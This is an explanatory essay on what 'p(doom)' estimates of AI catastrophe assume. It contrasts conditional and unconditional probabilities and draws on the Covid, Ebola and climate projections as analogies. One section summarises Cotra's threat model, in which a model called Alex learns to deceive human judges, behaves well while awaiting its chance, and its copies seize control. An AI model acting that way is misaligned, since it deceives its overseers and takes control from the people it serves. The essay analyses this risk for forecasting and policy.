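# What policy response does a probability of AI catastrophe assume?

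## Conditional and unconditional probabilities of AI catastrophe

P(doom) is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another disaster from which humanity never recovers. The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have used the term first, in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum whose members often state their beliefs as probabilities and worry more than most people about advanced AI. For years only they and AI researchers used it, partly as a dark joke. It spread further in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and prominent computer scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn of the danger.

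Most other people first encountered the term P(doom) in September 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads the Anthropic team that works on making AI systems act on human goals, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". Three days after Coxon's post, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" and a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. By October, the economics writer Tim Harford called the term "suddenly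 mainstream". In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) criticised the method, saying that people make up a number and give it a name.

### What kind of number it is

Most of the probabilities people meet in daily life rest on counting. An insurer counts past accidents among similar drivers. Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 70% chances of rain by counting whether it rained on about seven in ten of those days. Nobody can count past extinctions by AI, so a p(doom) figure is a credence, meaning a degree of belief expressed as a probability. Someone whose credence is 10% thinks the catastrophe is as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Two careful people can have very different credences.

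*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by two Princeton researchers, raises a different main objection, that estimates of human extinction from AI rest only on forecasters' judgment. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events or to a trustworthy theory. Asteroid risk has some of both, since astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Extinction from AI has neither. Their main evidence is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 still ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, was 0.38%.

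Forecasters' records on other questions also can't settle whom to believe. The researchers imagine two forecasters who both know the true chance of every event. The first always reports it, while the second reports 1% whenever the true chance is lower, and so greatly overstates very rare dangers. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take roughly a hundred million forecasts for the first to reliably score better than the second.

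Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, points out that when people hear percentages from experts, it is usually in rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, where a well-understood procedure produces the number. When a researcher at an AI company puts the probability of catastrophe at 20%, most of the audience will assume that number came from such a procedure too.

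These are good reasons to be wary of basing policy on the numbers, but they don't make the numbers meaningless. A guess of "one in ten" is intelligible if speaker and listener agree on what the guess is about, but people discussing p(doom) often don't agree on that.

### What the number is about

Probabilities of AI catastrophe are ambiguous in three well-known ways. The first is that people mean different events. Axios lists Hinton's 10–20% for human extinction near the 25% that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave for things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Even one person's estimates can vary widely depending on the event. In 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put about 20% on an AI takeover and about 50% on humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

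The time span matters as much. In a mid-2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause the death of at least a tenth of humanity was 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, a 24-fold difference between the first date and the last.

Estimates also differ in whether they assume that someone builds the dangerous system. Geoffrey Irving, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave 50% in October 2026, assuming that somebody creates superintelligence. Bengio's 20%, from 2023, included an even chance that AI would reach human level within a decade. Listing the two numbers together makes Irving and Bengio seem to disagree more than they may.

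In 2023, AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within the next 100 years. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 14.4%. The question specifies the event and the date, and it is unconditional, so it covers the chance that nobody builds AI capable of this. But it doesn't specify what respondents should assume about the response, meaning whatever governments, companies, researchers and the public do over those 100 years to reduce the danger.

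A reader who commented on *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* explained why this matters with an asteroid. Suppose astronomers find a large one on course for Earth, and suppose humanity would certainly manage to divert it. The probability of extinction is then about zero. It would be absurd to conclude that nobody need bother with the diversion, because the probability is about zero only on account of the diversion, and anyone who cancelled the mission would send it back up. There are two correct numbers here, one that counts the rescue and one that leaves it out, and a person deciding whether to pay for the rescue needs the one that leaves it out. (The same reader doubted that AI has any clean equivalent of "leaving it out", since making a system do what its owner wants is also ordinary product development.)

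Hubinger's post gave an event, all humans dead, and a time span, a decade, but no baseline, which is the response that an estimate assumes. CBS News repeated the figure without a baseline in its headline, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). Maxwell (2026) added one in the opening paragraph of *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, describing the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards". Hubinger may well have meant that, but he may equally have meant the chance given all the safeguards he expects people to put in place. In that case, he would put the chance without safeguards higher than 10%, perhaps much higher. His next sentence, that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, fits either reading.

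### The arithmetic

Write C for the catastrophe and R for some response. The *conditional* probability P(C | R), read "the probability of C given R", is how likely the catastrophe is on the supposition that the response is R. Formally,

P(C | R) = P(C and R) / P(R),

which is the share of R's probability in which C happens as well. The *unconditional* probability, plain P(C), supposes nothing about the response. That doesn't mean it ignores the response. It has to take every possible response into account, each in proportion to its likelihood.

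To see how, divide the possible responses into a list R₁, R₂, … Rₙ such that exactly one of them will happen. Any catastrophe must then arrive in the company of exactly one item on the list, so P(C) is the sum of all the terms P(C and Rᵢ). Rewriting each term with the definition above gives the law of total probability:

P(C) = P(R₁) × P(C | R₁) + P(R₂) × P(C | R₂) + … + P(Rₙ) × P(C | Rₙ)

The unconditional probability is a weighted average of the conditional ones, and the weights are the forecaster's opinions about what people will do.

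Suppose a forecaster, A, considers only two responses. Under business as usual, concern about the danger and the resources devoted to it stay at today's level, though this baseline is harder to define than it sounds. A strong response is a large and competent effort. She thinks the risk is 40% under business as usual and 10% under a strong response, and that a strong response is 75% likely.

| Response | How likely A thinks it | Risk given that response | Contribution to the total |
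|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 25% | 40% | 10 percentage points |
| Strong response | 75% | 10% | 7.5 percentage points |
| Unconditional estimate | | | 17.5% |

In 250 of a thousand imagined futures, people make no added effort to prevent an AI catastrophe, and 100 of those futures end in catastrophe. In the other 750, people make the effort, and 75 still end in catastrophe. The overall probability of catastrophe is therefore 175 in a thousand, or 17.5%. More than half of the catastrophes occur in the 250 futures without the added effort.

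Suppose someone asks A, "What's your p(doom)?" She says 40% if she takes the question to be about how dangerous our current path is, and 17.5% if she takes it to be about what she thinks will actually happen. Both answers are honest and come from the same beliefs. A journalist who heard the 40% in March and the 17.5% in June could report that A had become much more optimistic, when her beliefs had not changed.

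A's unconditional estimate can also change when she learns nothing new about AI. If q is the probability she gives to a strong response, her estimate is 40% minus q times 30 percentage points. It ranges from 40%, if she is sure there will be no strong response, to 10%, if she is sure there will be one. If a promising bill dies in committee and her q drops from 75% to 50%, her estimate rises from 17.5% to 25%.

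### Two meanings of "all-things-considered"

Forecasters sometimes label a figure "all-things-considered", but people use that label for two separate adjustments. It can mean that the forecaster has averaged over the responses she expects, as A did to get 17.5%. It can also mean that she has corrected her own opinion for the chance that she is wrong, usually by moving it toward other people's opinions. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom using the phrase in this second sense, when he writes that the error-proneness of our assessments is "something we must factor into our all-things-considered probability assignments".

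A forum post from 2026 shows the correction with its working. The writer broke the case for doom into eleven steps, gave each a probability and multiplied them, which produced an "inside view" of 42.22%. The median superforecaster, at 0.88% by 2050, plainly disagreed. The writer decided to give the superforecasters 60% of the weight and keep 40%:

0.88% + 0.4 × (42.22% − 0.88%) = 17.42%

These numbers are almost the same as A's 40% and 17.5%, but the resemblance is coincidental and misleading. A reached the lower figure by accounting for what humanity will probably do, while the forum writer reached it by deferring to other forecasters. The writer's 42.22% already included some of humanity's response, because one of the eleven steps was whether people would catch a misaligned AI and stop it in time, and the writer gave them a 30% chance. Deferring to the superforecasters' 0.88% also brought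 in whatever they had assumed about the response, which the figure doesn't show.

Deference to other people's views can also affect an estimate more than everything else that goes into it. A year earlier, the same writer had an inside view of 37.5% and an all-things-considered estimate of 3.38%. Over that year, the inside view changed by less than five points, but the published all-things-considered estimate rose fivefold, mostly because the writer discounted the inside view less heavily.

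Hinton has given two figures for the risk. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a collection of quotations on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in 2024 that he thinks the risk is "more than 50 percent", which is his own impression. Newspapers usually print 10–20%, his estimate after allowing for the views of people who disagree with him. The lower figure reflects that adjustment, not faith in regulators.

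A forecaster can both average over possible responses and defer to a colleague's estimate. If A averaged her 17.5% with the 0.5% of a colleague she respects, she would publish 9%, which is "all-things-considered" in both senses. Readers could not work out from that figure that she puts the risk at 40% on the present course. "Unconditional" is the safer word for an estimate that averages over responses, since nobody uses it to mean deferring to a colleague. Some people who take the danger very seriously, including the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, object to the term p(doom) altogether.

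## Business as usual as a baseline

Forecaster A's 40% was her estimate of the risk under business as usual. People who worry about AI rarely use that phrase, and more often say that catastrophe will happen "by default", "if nothing changes" or "on the current path". They use these phrases interchangeably, but the phrases can mean at least three different things.

### Three meanings of "default"

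Suppose a flood-prone riverside town spends a million pounds a year on flood walls and has been raising that budget by about a tenth every year. Someone asks the town's engineer how likely a disastrous flood is by 2050, "by default".

The engineer could assume that the council keeps spending exactly a million pounds a year, which is business as usual with effort frozen at today's level. She could assume that the budget keeps growing by a tenth a year, which is the current trajectory. Or she could assume that the council stops spending and lets the walls crumble, which is no effort. Her probability will be highest with no effort and lowest on the current trajectory, and all three numbers can be correct because each assumes a different level of spending.

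Which number matters depends on who is asking. A councillor who wants to abolish the flood budget needs the no-effort number. Someone thinking of buying a house by the river wants a forecast, and the current-trajectory number is the closest available. But it leaves out the chance that a near miss leads the council to double the budget, or that a recession empties it.

Under business as usual, today's AI laws and safety work stay as they are. This differs from the current trajectory, in which safety teams keep growing and laws now in progress come into force, and from no effort at all, in which safety teams disband.

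Keeping safety effort at "today's level" could mean keeping either the same budget in dollars or the same share of spending. If AI companies double their spending on new models, a safety budget that stays the same in dollars falls to half its former share of the total, and it would have to double to keep that share. The meaning of "today" also depends on when the estimate was made. An estimate from 2022 assumes the level of effort in 2022, which someone who quotes it in 2026 may not notice. Few people expect effort to stay constant, and the philosopher Toby Ord rejects business as usual for his own estimates because he expects people to respond to the danger.

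### Why "no effort" is hard to imagine for AI

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the unknowns with AI are technological progress and governance, not the behaviour of a physical system. Malcolm Sharpe, a reader of their blog, AI Snake Oil, discussed what this means for baselines in the same comment where he gave the example of diverting an asteroid.

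An estimate of the risk from an asteroid can easily leave out human actions. This is harder for climate change, since people cause it, but Sharpe thought there was still a reasonably clear distinction between business as usual and mitigation. Without some outside incentive, a factory owner has no reason to care about the factory's carbon dioxide, so a world in which nobody mitigates could exist.

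AI would not exist without people, so forecasters cannot set a baseline by leaving out human action. They instead have to imagine that people keep making AI more capable while nobody makes it any safer. Sharpe called this hopelessly unrealistic, since nobody wants to buy an assistant that ignores instructions.

The history of chatbots supports Sharpe here. Researchers worried about AI safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the highly rated ones. The same method then made language models pleasant enough to sell to millions of people. A forecaster who wants to subtract "safety work" has to decide whether to subtract this method too, and without it the AI industry might have been too small to worry about.

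A baseline can be clear even if it includes some precautions against catastrophe. A forecaster can include everything that companies do to sell their products and leave out whatever they would do only for fear of a catastrophe. Sharpe therefore went too far in concluding that the lack of a clean baseline makes probabilities of AI catastrophe entirely useless.

### An argument that states its baseline

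In 2022, Ajeya Cotra, who then worked on AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, drew the line in roughly that place in the title of *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company, Magma, that trains one powerful model, Alex, on many kinds of work by having people judge the results.

The judges make mistakes, so Alex sometimes scores higher by deceiving them than by being honest, and training reinforces whatever scores well. While Magma is in control, this does limited damage. Magma then sets many copies of Alex to work on research, and they transform the world faster than people can follow. By that point, Cotra argued, the best way for the copies to get high scores, or achieve almost any other goal, is to seize and keep control. If people catch an early attempt and penalise it, they may only train Alex to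 be more patient.

Cotra concluded that a takeover is more likely than not if three assumptions hold:

- Companies race forward, training the most powerful models they can, and don't stop before those models could defeat humanity.
- Training on human feedback scales far, so that bigger models and harder tasks are enough to produce AI that can do advanced science on its own.
- Companies make only a "naive safety effort". They work hard on everyday safety but take only the most basic and obvious steps against a takeover.

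So her "more likely than not" was a conditional probability. She found the assumption about training plausible enough to examine. She adopted the other two as a starting point, she wrote, "not because I believe they are true." In her experience, when people asked how likely an AI takeover was, they soon argued about how society would respond to warning signs. She wanted to set that argument aside and work out what would happen without special precautions, so that people could then discuss which ones to take.

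Cotra didn't consider the two assumptions far-fetched. She was less hopeful than many safety researchers that companies would slow down as AI got close to being dangerous, because she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race ahead and put pressure on everyone else. Readers can't work out her unconditional estimate from the essay, and reporting that "Cotra thinks AI takeover is more likely than not" leaves out the assumptions her claim depends on.

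Cotra's baseline also addresses Sharpe's objection. Magma does a great deal of safety work, such as training Alex not to make prejudiced remarks, encourage self-harm or delete a customer's code, because those failures would ruin the product. Cotra argued that ordinary methods could fix all of these problems without reducing the risk of takeover, since a model waiting for its chance would behave well in the meantime. Much of the disagreement about AI risk depends on whether she is right, which is a factual question. If the control that companies need to sell products also prevents takeovers, business as usual is fairly safe. Otherwise, it produces AI that looks safe only as long as that is to the AI's advantage.

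Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky defined his terms the same way in Cold Takes' *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*. He argued that disaster is likely "by default", by which he meant without specific countermeasures, if today's development methods lead directly to powerful enough AI.

Assuming present techniques can also make a risk estimate misleading. In *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, a LessWrong user recommends separating the risk if people build superintelligence soon, "under present conditions using present techniques", from the risk all things considered. One commenter objected that people will build superintelligence with whatever techniques they have by then, not present ones, so the first number could drastically overestimate the danger. The commenter also expected frustrating conversations in which one person estimates the risk under present techniques and another repeats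 the estimate as a forecast of the current trajectory.

The prediction about conversations seems right. The claim about overestimating is less certain, because new techniques could also make AI harder to control. Still, a probability of catastrophe that assumes present techniques applies to a case that may never arise, and it is mainly useful for showing how much the new techniques would have to achieve.

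Some people prefer a probability that assumes business as usual because the realistic alternative is so hard to estimate. In the comments on *The Problem*, an essay from Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one commenter thought that having three years to work with nearly human-level AI would make a takeover about three times less likely. Someone replied that nobody can be very confident about how such a period would go, and that a similar intuition leads MIRI to talk about "default outcomes".

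### Half a million deaths

Epidemiologists have published projections that assume no policy response for much longer than AI researchers have, and they have learned how the public reacts to them. The best-known case dates from 16 March 2020, a week before Britain's first Covid-19 lockdown.

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) simulated the COVID-19 epidemic in Great Britain and the United States person by person. Each person belonged to a household and, where applicable, a school or workplace, and could catch the virus there or in the wider community. The Imperial College London team assumed that each case would at first infect an average of 2.4 others and that 0.9% of infected people would die. They projected that if nobody did anything, 81% of the population would catch the virus, and about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Most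 of the British total follows from the two percentages, since 0.9% of 81% of 65 million people is about 470,000.

The authors didn't expect this to happen. They introduced the scenario as the "(unlikely) absence" of any control measures or spontaneous changes in behaviour. Earlier in the report they had written that people would very probably change their behaviour even if no government told them to. The 510,000 was there for comparison with the results of doing something:

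| What people do | Deaths in Great Britain |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and nobody changes their behaviour | 510,000 |
| Mitigation: the sick and their households stay home, and over-70s cut their contacts | about 250,000 |
| Suppression: the whole population cuts its contacts for most of two years | 8,700 to 98,000, depending on the measures and when they start |

Neil Ferguson, who led the team, described the weeks around its publication in a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). Until about 13 March, the government's scientific advisers understood the goal to be mitigation, so the trajectory in early March was something like the middle row. Ferguson complained then that officials were treating the projections as unlikely to come true. At a meeting on 10 March, he asked the Downing Street officials whether they knew what 4,000 to 6,000 deaths a day would feel like. That evening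 he wrote to one of them that the Prime Minister and Cabinet should understand that "this is what is likely to happen" under their plans.

After the plans changed, people began to make the opposite mistake. Nine days after publishing *Report 9*, Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that UK deaths were now unlikely to exceed 20,000, and some people took this as an admission that the first figure had been wrong. The Washington Examiner's *Imperial College scientist says 500K coronavirus death projection in UK remains unchanged* (2020) reported his explanation that the half-million still stood for an epidemic without controls, and that the 20,000 took account of the lockdown. The fact-checking site Truth or Fiction (2020) pointed out that his team had meanwhile raised its estimate of how fast the virus spread, which does not suggest he was backing down.

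The explanation didn't help much. By November a widely shared image listed "500,000 deaths" among Ferguson's failed predictions, a claim that The Ferret's *Fact check* (2020) rated false. *Should infectious disease modelling research be subject to ethics review?*, a journal article, also refers to the half-million as a prediction. The Imperial team made the mistake easier by writing that "in an unmitigated epidemic, we would predict approximately 510,000 deaths", because the condition is easy to lose when someone shortens the sentence.

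The outcome can't show whether the estimate of 510,000 deaths without intervention was accurate. By the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's public hearing on 3 October 2023, more than 230,000 UK death certificates mentioned Covid-19, but by then the country had been through three lockdowns and had a vaccine.

Other modellers who assumed no controls got lower numbers. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 cases, deaths, and demand for hospital services in the UK* gives 350,000 deaths, with a range from 170,000 to 480,000. *Predictions of COVID-19 dynamics in the UK* gives 201,000 for 2020 alone. Because the modellers stated their baseline, everyone could see that they disagreed about the virus rather than about what the government would do.

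Bulgaria offers a rough check. It had largely lifted its restrictions by autumn 2020 and didn't significantly reimpose them. Ferguson told the Inquiry that 0.25% of the population died in November and December, and another 0.2% in a second wave the next spring. Together that is more than half the death rate that *Report 9* gives for Britain with no response, in about five months of epidemic waves. The high projection was at least in the right region. (A widely quoted estimate in NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020), that lockdown had saved 470,000 British lives by early May, is weaker evidence, because the deaths that didn't happen in that sum come out of a model too.)

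The estimate of 20,000 deaths, by contrast, assumed a lockdown, and the lockdown happened, so it's fair to call that estimate wrong. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry later estimated that locking down a week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000, which implies that roughly 48,000 people died in England alone. Even the Inquiry had trouble describing a hypothetical case. Its summary said that modelling "has established" the 48%. The statistics regulator objected that this sounded too certain, and the Inquiry's secretary, Connah (2026), conceded that the summary hadn't made the uncertainty clear enough.

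### A million Ebola cases

*Report 9* assumed no effort at all. A projection by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in September 2014, when Ebola was spreading in West Africa, came close to assuming literal business as usual. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) used a spreadsheet model that divided patients into those in a treatment unit, those at home with some protection for others, and those at home with none. In late August, only about 10% of patients were in treatment units, and another 8% were at home with some protection for others.

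Cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone were doubling about every 20 days. If that continued until 20 January 2015, with no new interventions and no change in behaviour, the two countries would have 550,000 cases, or 1.4 million after correcting for unreported cases. Seven doublings fit between the end of August and 20 January, enough to multiply the number of cases by 128.

The model also included a scenario in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units or safely isolated at home by late December, and the epidemic was nearly over by 20 January. Each month's delay in starting these measures roughly tripled the number of daily cases at the peak. According to the paper's summary, governments had just promised to pay for such measures, and the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as these took effect. In its separate *Questions and Answers* (2014), the CDC described its estimates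 as "a warning and a call to action".

The Science News headline *More than 1 million Ebola cases may hit West Africa by January* (2014) had no "if", although the article did. Avian Flu Diary's *CDC Statements On MMWR Ebola Estimates* (2014), a blog post from the day after publication, observed that reporters had generally put the CDC's caveats much further down the page than the number.

Over the whole epidemic, the two countries reported about 25,000 cases. The response the CDC called for doesn't fully explain why the total was so much lower than projected, because in Liberia new cases were already falling before most of the treatment units that American troops were building had opened. Families had changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead, and local health workers had been isolating patients. These changes were part of the reason the "business as usual" projection was wrong.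 The CDC had listed such spontaneous changes first among its model's limitations, and had suggested that projecting only about three months ahead might be better.

### The climate scenario that became "business as usual"

With Covid-19 and Ebola, the scientists stated their baseline and other people dropped it. Climate researchers attached a misleading label themselves.

Climate modellers needed a common set of futures to compare their models, so in the late 2000s they agreed on four. RCP8.5 was the hottest, with greenhouse gases and other human influences trapping an extra 8.5 watts per square metre by 2100. It assumed a large population, slow technological progress, no climate policy and very heavy coal use. Its emissions were higher than in about nine out of ten no-policy scenarios published by then, so it was a pessimistic picture of a world without climate policy. Many studies of climate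 damage nevertheless presented it as "business as usual", and readers understandably took that to mean the world was heading there.

In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to treating RCP8.5 as business as usual. RCP8.5 requires coal use to grow about fivefold by the end of the century, and coal use had barely grown since 2013. They estimated about 3°C of warming by 2100 under the policies then in place, compared with almost 5°C under RCP8.5. They argued that researchers could keep using RCP8.5 as a worst case, as long as they stopped presenting it as the likely outcome.

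Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the scenario later that year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 were within 1% of the RCP8.5 path, and argued that it remained useful for planning up to mid-century. Their point is fair for the near term, but fifteen years of similar emissions can't show that the world will burn five times as much coal in 2100. Hausfather and Peters's view has since largely prevailed. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the scenarios for the next generation of climate models, set their highest one below the old extreme because they judged emissions that high to be implausible, given cheaper renewable energy, climate policies and recent trends.

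Cheaper renewables also weaken Sharpe's contrast between climate and AI. Governments subsidised solar panels partly to protect the climate, but manufacturers also made them cheaper to sell more of them. Anyone defining a "no mitigation" baseline for the climate has to decide whether to include those commercial price cuts, just as anyone defining one for AI has to decide whether to include a company's efforts to make its chatbot obedient for the sake of sales.

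### Scoring a projection whose assumption failed

A conditional projection works like a conditional bet. Suppose someone bets that a horse will win if it rains. If the day is dry, the bookmaker returns the stake. Likewise, when a projection's condition fails, the outcome doesn't count for or against it, so the 230,000 death certificates couldn't refute the projection of 510,000.

That makes it easy for forecasters to explain away a wrong forecast unless they write the condition down clearly beforehand. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist at Edinburgh, told a UK Parliament committee that modellers should give a range of outcomes under carefully specified scenarios, and that a single prediction isn't helpful. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub has done this since December 2020. Its organisers write a small set of scenarios, often four, by combining two assumptions about one factor, such as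 how many people get vaccinated, with two about another. Several teams then run their own models on the same scenarios, and the hub publishes each result with its assumptions.

In 2023 Emily Howerton and colleagues evaluated the hub's projections. They first compared each scenario's assumptions with what had happened, then judged the projections mainly on the periods when the assumptions had stayed close to reality. This method separates errors in the assumptions from errors in the modeling based on them. The assumptions stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until a new variant arrived that nobody had planned for. During those periods, the teams' combined projection was more reliable than any single model.

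Modellers can also correct a projection's assumptions afterwards. Hausfather and three colleagues did so with 17 projections of global temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed. Some of the others missed because their makers had misjudged how much people would emit, not how the climate would respond. Once the team allowed for such errors, 14 of the 17 matched.

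### What carries over to AI

People can misread AI forecasts in exactly the same way. If governments respond forcefully to AI and no catastrophe comes, somebody will make an image listing failed predictions from 2026, and it will include estimates that assumed no such response.

AI forecasters could use the same excuse, and they could abuse it more easily. Epidemiologists could check whether a country had locked down, but Cotra's "naive safety effort" is much vaguer, because people could argue for years about whether a safety measure was basic and obvious or a specific countermeasure. A forecaster who gave a high probability of catastrophe on that baseline could explain any decade without one by saying that the countermeasures must have worked.

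The models and data used for Ebola don't carry over to AI, because nobody has observed a small AI takeover and measured how fast it grew. The CDC team had 2,914 reported Ebola cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone to work from. It could test its model within two weeks, when the projected totals were 8.8% too high for Liberia and 7.6% too low for Sierra Leone. Scientists had also already observed the beginning of the no-response case, since the disease had spread with little to slow it in the early weeks of both epidemics.

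AI forecasters also can't substitute the actual response afterwards, as Hausfather's team did. Climate scientists can change the emissions and run the equations again. An estimate such as a 40% risk under business as usual usually rests only on someone's judgment about a world in which people fail to react, so that person would have to make a new judgment about what difference the reaction made.

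## Expected responses from society

A forecaster who finds it unrealistic to assume no one will react can predict how people will react and include that in the estimate. Toby Ord did this in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from any cause over the next hundred years at 1 in 6, and wrote that this was his best guess "taking our responses into account".

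He thought an estimate that assumed business as usual would overstate the chance of catastrophe, because people would make substantial efforts to reduce the risks as they grew.

### Russian roulette with one bullet or two

Ord wrote that humanity had been heading for Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but that people would probably take one out before pulling the trigger. He thought they might have time to take out the other if they really tried.

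In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), Ord estimates a 1 in 3 chance of existential catastrophe over a century in which humanity keeps growing more powerful and mostly ignores the risks. He expects society's response to halve that chance, to 1 in 6.

He also wondered in the interview whether the headline figure should be 1 in 3. If a thorough effort could eliminate the whole risk, then 1 in 3 is the amount people could remove, and anyone deciding how hard to try needs that number. He stayed with 1 in 6 partly because a probability normally means a best guess at the chance that something happens. He also found business as usual hard to define.

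The 1 in 6 alone doesn't show what kind of response Ord expects. He would get that number if he were certain that people will remove exactly one bullet, or if he thought them equally likely to remove both or neither, since half of 1 in 3 is 1 in 6. In the first case humanity is sure to make a mediocre effort, while in the second the risk depends on whether it makes an effort at all. Ord's wording, that we will "probably remove one", is closer to the first.

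Arden Koehler, one of the interviewers, asked Ord why he expected any effort. Ord answered that the two largest risks, AI and engineered pandemics, came from technologies that were still immature. As these matured, signs of their power, including near misses, would become impossible to ignore and would probably lead people to take the risks seriously. He hoped that those who were already worried would convince everyone else sooner. Readers can compare this political prediction with what has happened since 2020.

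### How much of the response is in the figure for AI

AI accounts for more than half of Ord's total. He gave 1 in 10 to AI that doesn't share human goals, 1 in 30 to engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each to nuclear war and climate change. He explained the 1 in 10 as about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, multiplied by a 20% chance that, if they did, humanity would fail to stay in charge of its own future.

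Ord's doubling of the risk under business as usual, from 1 in 6 to 1 in 3, applies to the total. Doubling his 1 in 10 for AI to 1 in 5 would be a guess, because his image of the two bullets doesn't divide the increase of about 17 percentage points among the threats. The risk from AI under business as usual could be anywhere from 10%, if none of the increase came from AI, to about 27%, if all of it did. The bottom of that range seems unlikely, since AI was one of the two technologies Ord named when he explained why he expected a response.

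Society's response could also affect either probability. A treaty against building superhuman AI would reduce the 50%, and better methods of controlling such AI would reduce the 20%. The 20% already allows for whatever safety work and regulation Ord expects by the time somebody builds it, so it would be a mistake to quote that figure as the danger of the technology by itself.

### Lowering a risk and learning that it was lower

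An estimate can fall because people made the world safer or because they learned it was safer than they had thought. Ord illustrated the difference with climate change in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024.

How bad climate change gets depends partly on how much carbon people emit. Ord said that the world was clearly not on the RCP8.5 path, and that efforts to limit climate change had brought emissions below business as usual. That is a causal change, since people's actions reduced the risk.

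Another is how much warming the carbon produces. Scientists measure this as the eventual warming if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled from its pre-industrial level. When Ord wrote his book, the UN's climate panel put the likely figure between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, a range that had barely changed in 40 years. The panel has since narrowed it to between 2.5°C and 4°C. Much of the existential risk came from the chance of a very sensitive climate, so the narrower range lowered Ord's estimate, although the climate itself was no less sensitive. He called this kind of change evidential.

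It is sometimes hard to tell which kind of change has happened. As Hausfather and Peters argued, RCP8.5 was a worst case, not the likely outcome. Part of the apparent progress since then therefore also reflects better evidence, because people had overestimated the emissions they were heading for. Anyone who credits climate policy with the whole drop from RCP8.5 will expect too much of policy against other threats.

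Political news about AI can change an estimate in two ways. A law that requires safety tests reduces the risk if the tests work. Its passage is also evidence of how readily governments act, so a forecaster may consider further laws more likely.

But a forecaster who has already counted the response she expects shouldn't become much more optimistic when it arrives on schedule. Take forecaster A, who thinks the risk is 40% under business as usual and 10% with a strong response, and the bill whose death in committee would cut her chance of a strong response from 75% to 50%. Suppose that if the bill passed, she would raise that chance to 90%, which makes her estimate of catastrophe 13%. If it died, her estimate would be 25%. Her current 17.5% has to be the average of the two, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, and that works out only if she gives the bill a 62.5% chance:

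62.5% × 13% + 37.5% × 25% = 17.5%

The more confident she is that the bill will pass, the less its passing should cheer her up.

This may be one reason Ord didn't lower his estimate of 1 in 10 after the news of 2023. In his talk he described an "amazing shift" in 16 months. Eminent AI scientists had warned of extinction, 28 countries and the EU had signed a declaration on AI safety, and the US and UK had set up safety institutes. Yet it wasn't clear to him whether the overall risk had risen or fallen. He explained that companies were also racing harder, and that he had rounded his figures too coarsely for them to move much. He had also predicted in 2020 that people would take the risk more seriously, so his estimate already included some of this good news.

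### Sleepwalk bias

Ord allowed for a response that halves the risk. Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argued that most people who predict disasters underestimate society's response because they imagine everyone else sleepwalking into the disaster. For example, Marx thought that the ruling classes would fail to head off a bloody revolution, and later writers expected the world to exhaust its resources or its computers to fail at the start of the year 2000. Schubert thought that most or all of these predictions could have come true if people hadn't worked hard to prevent these disasters, as they often do when pressed.

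He suggested two causes. It's easier to extend a trend than to work out what people will do to stop it. People also slide between forecasts and warnings, where a warning describes what will happen unless somebody acts. A warning that readers take for a forecast will look too pessimistic. (Schubert added that forecasts may move people more than warnings do, which gives the people who make them a reason to blur the two.)

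A would show sleepwalk bias if she offered her 40% as a forecast. Her 17.5% and Ord's 1 in 6 already account for society's expected response. A reader who lowers either number because "people always respond in the end" counts that response twice.

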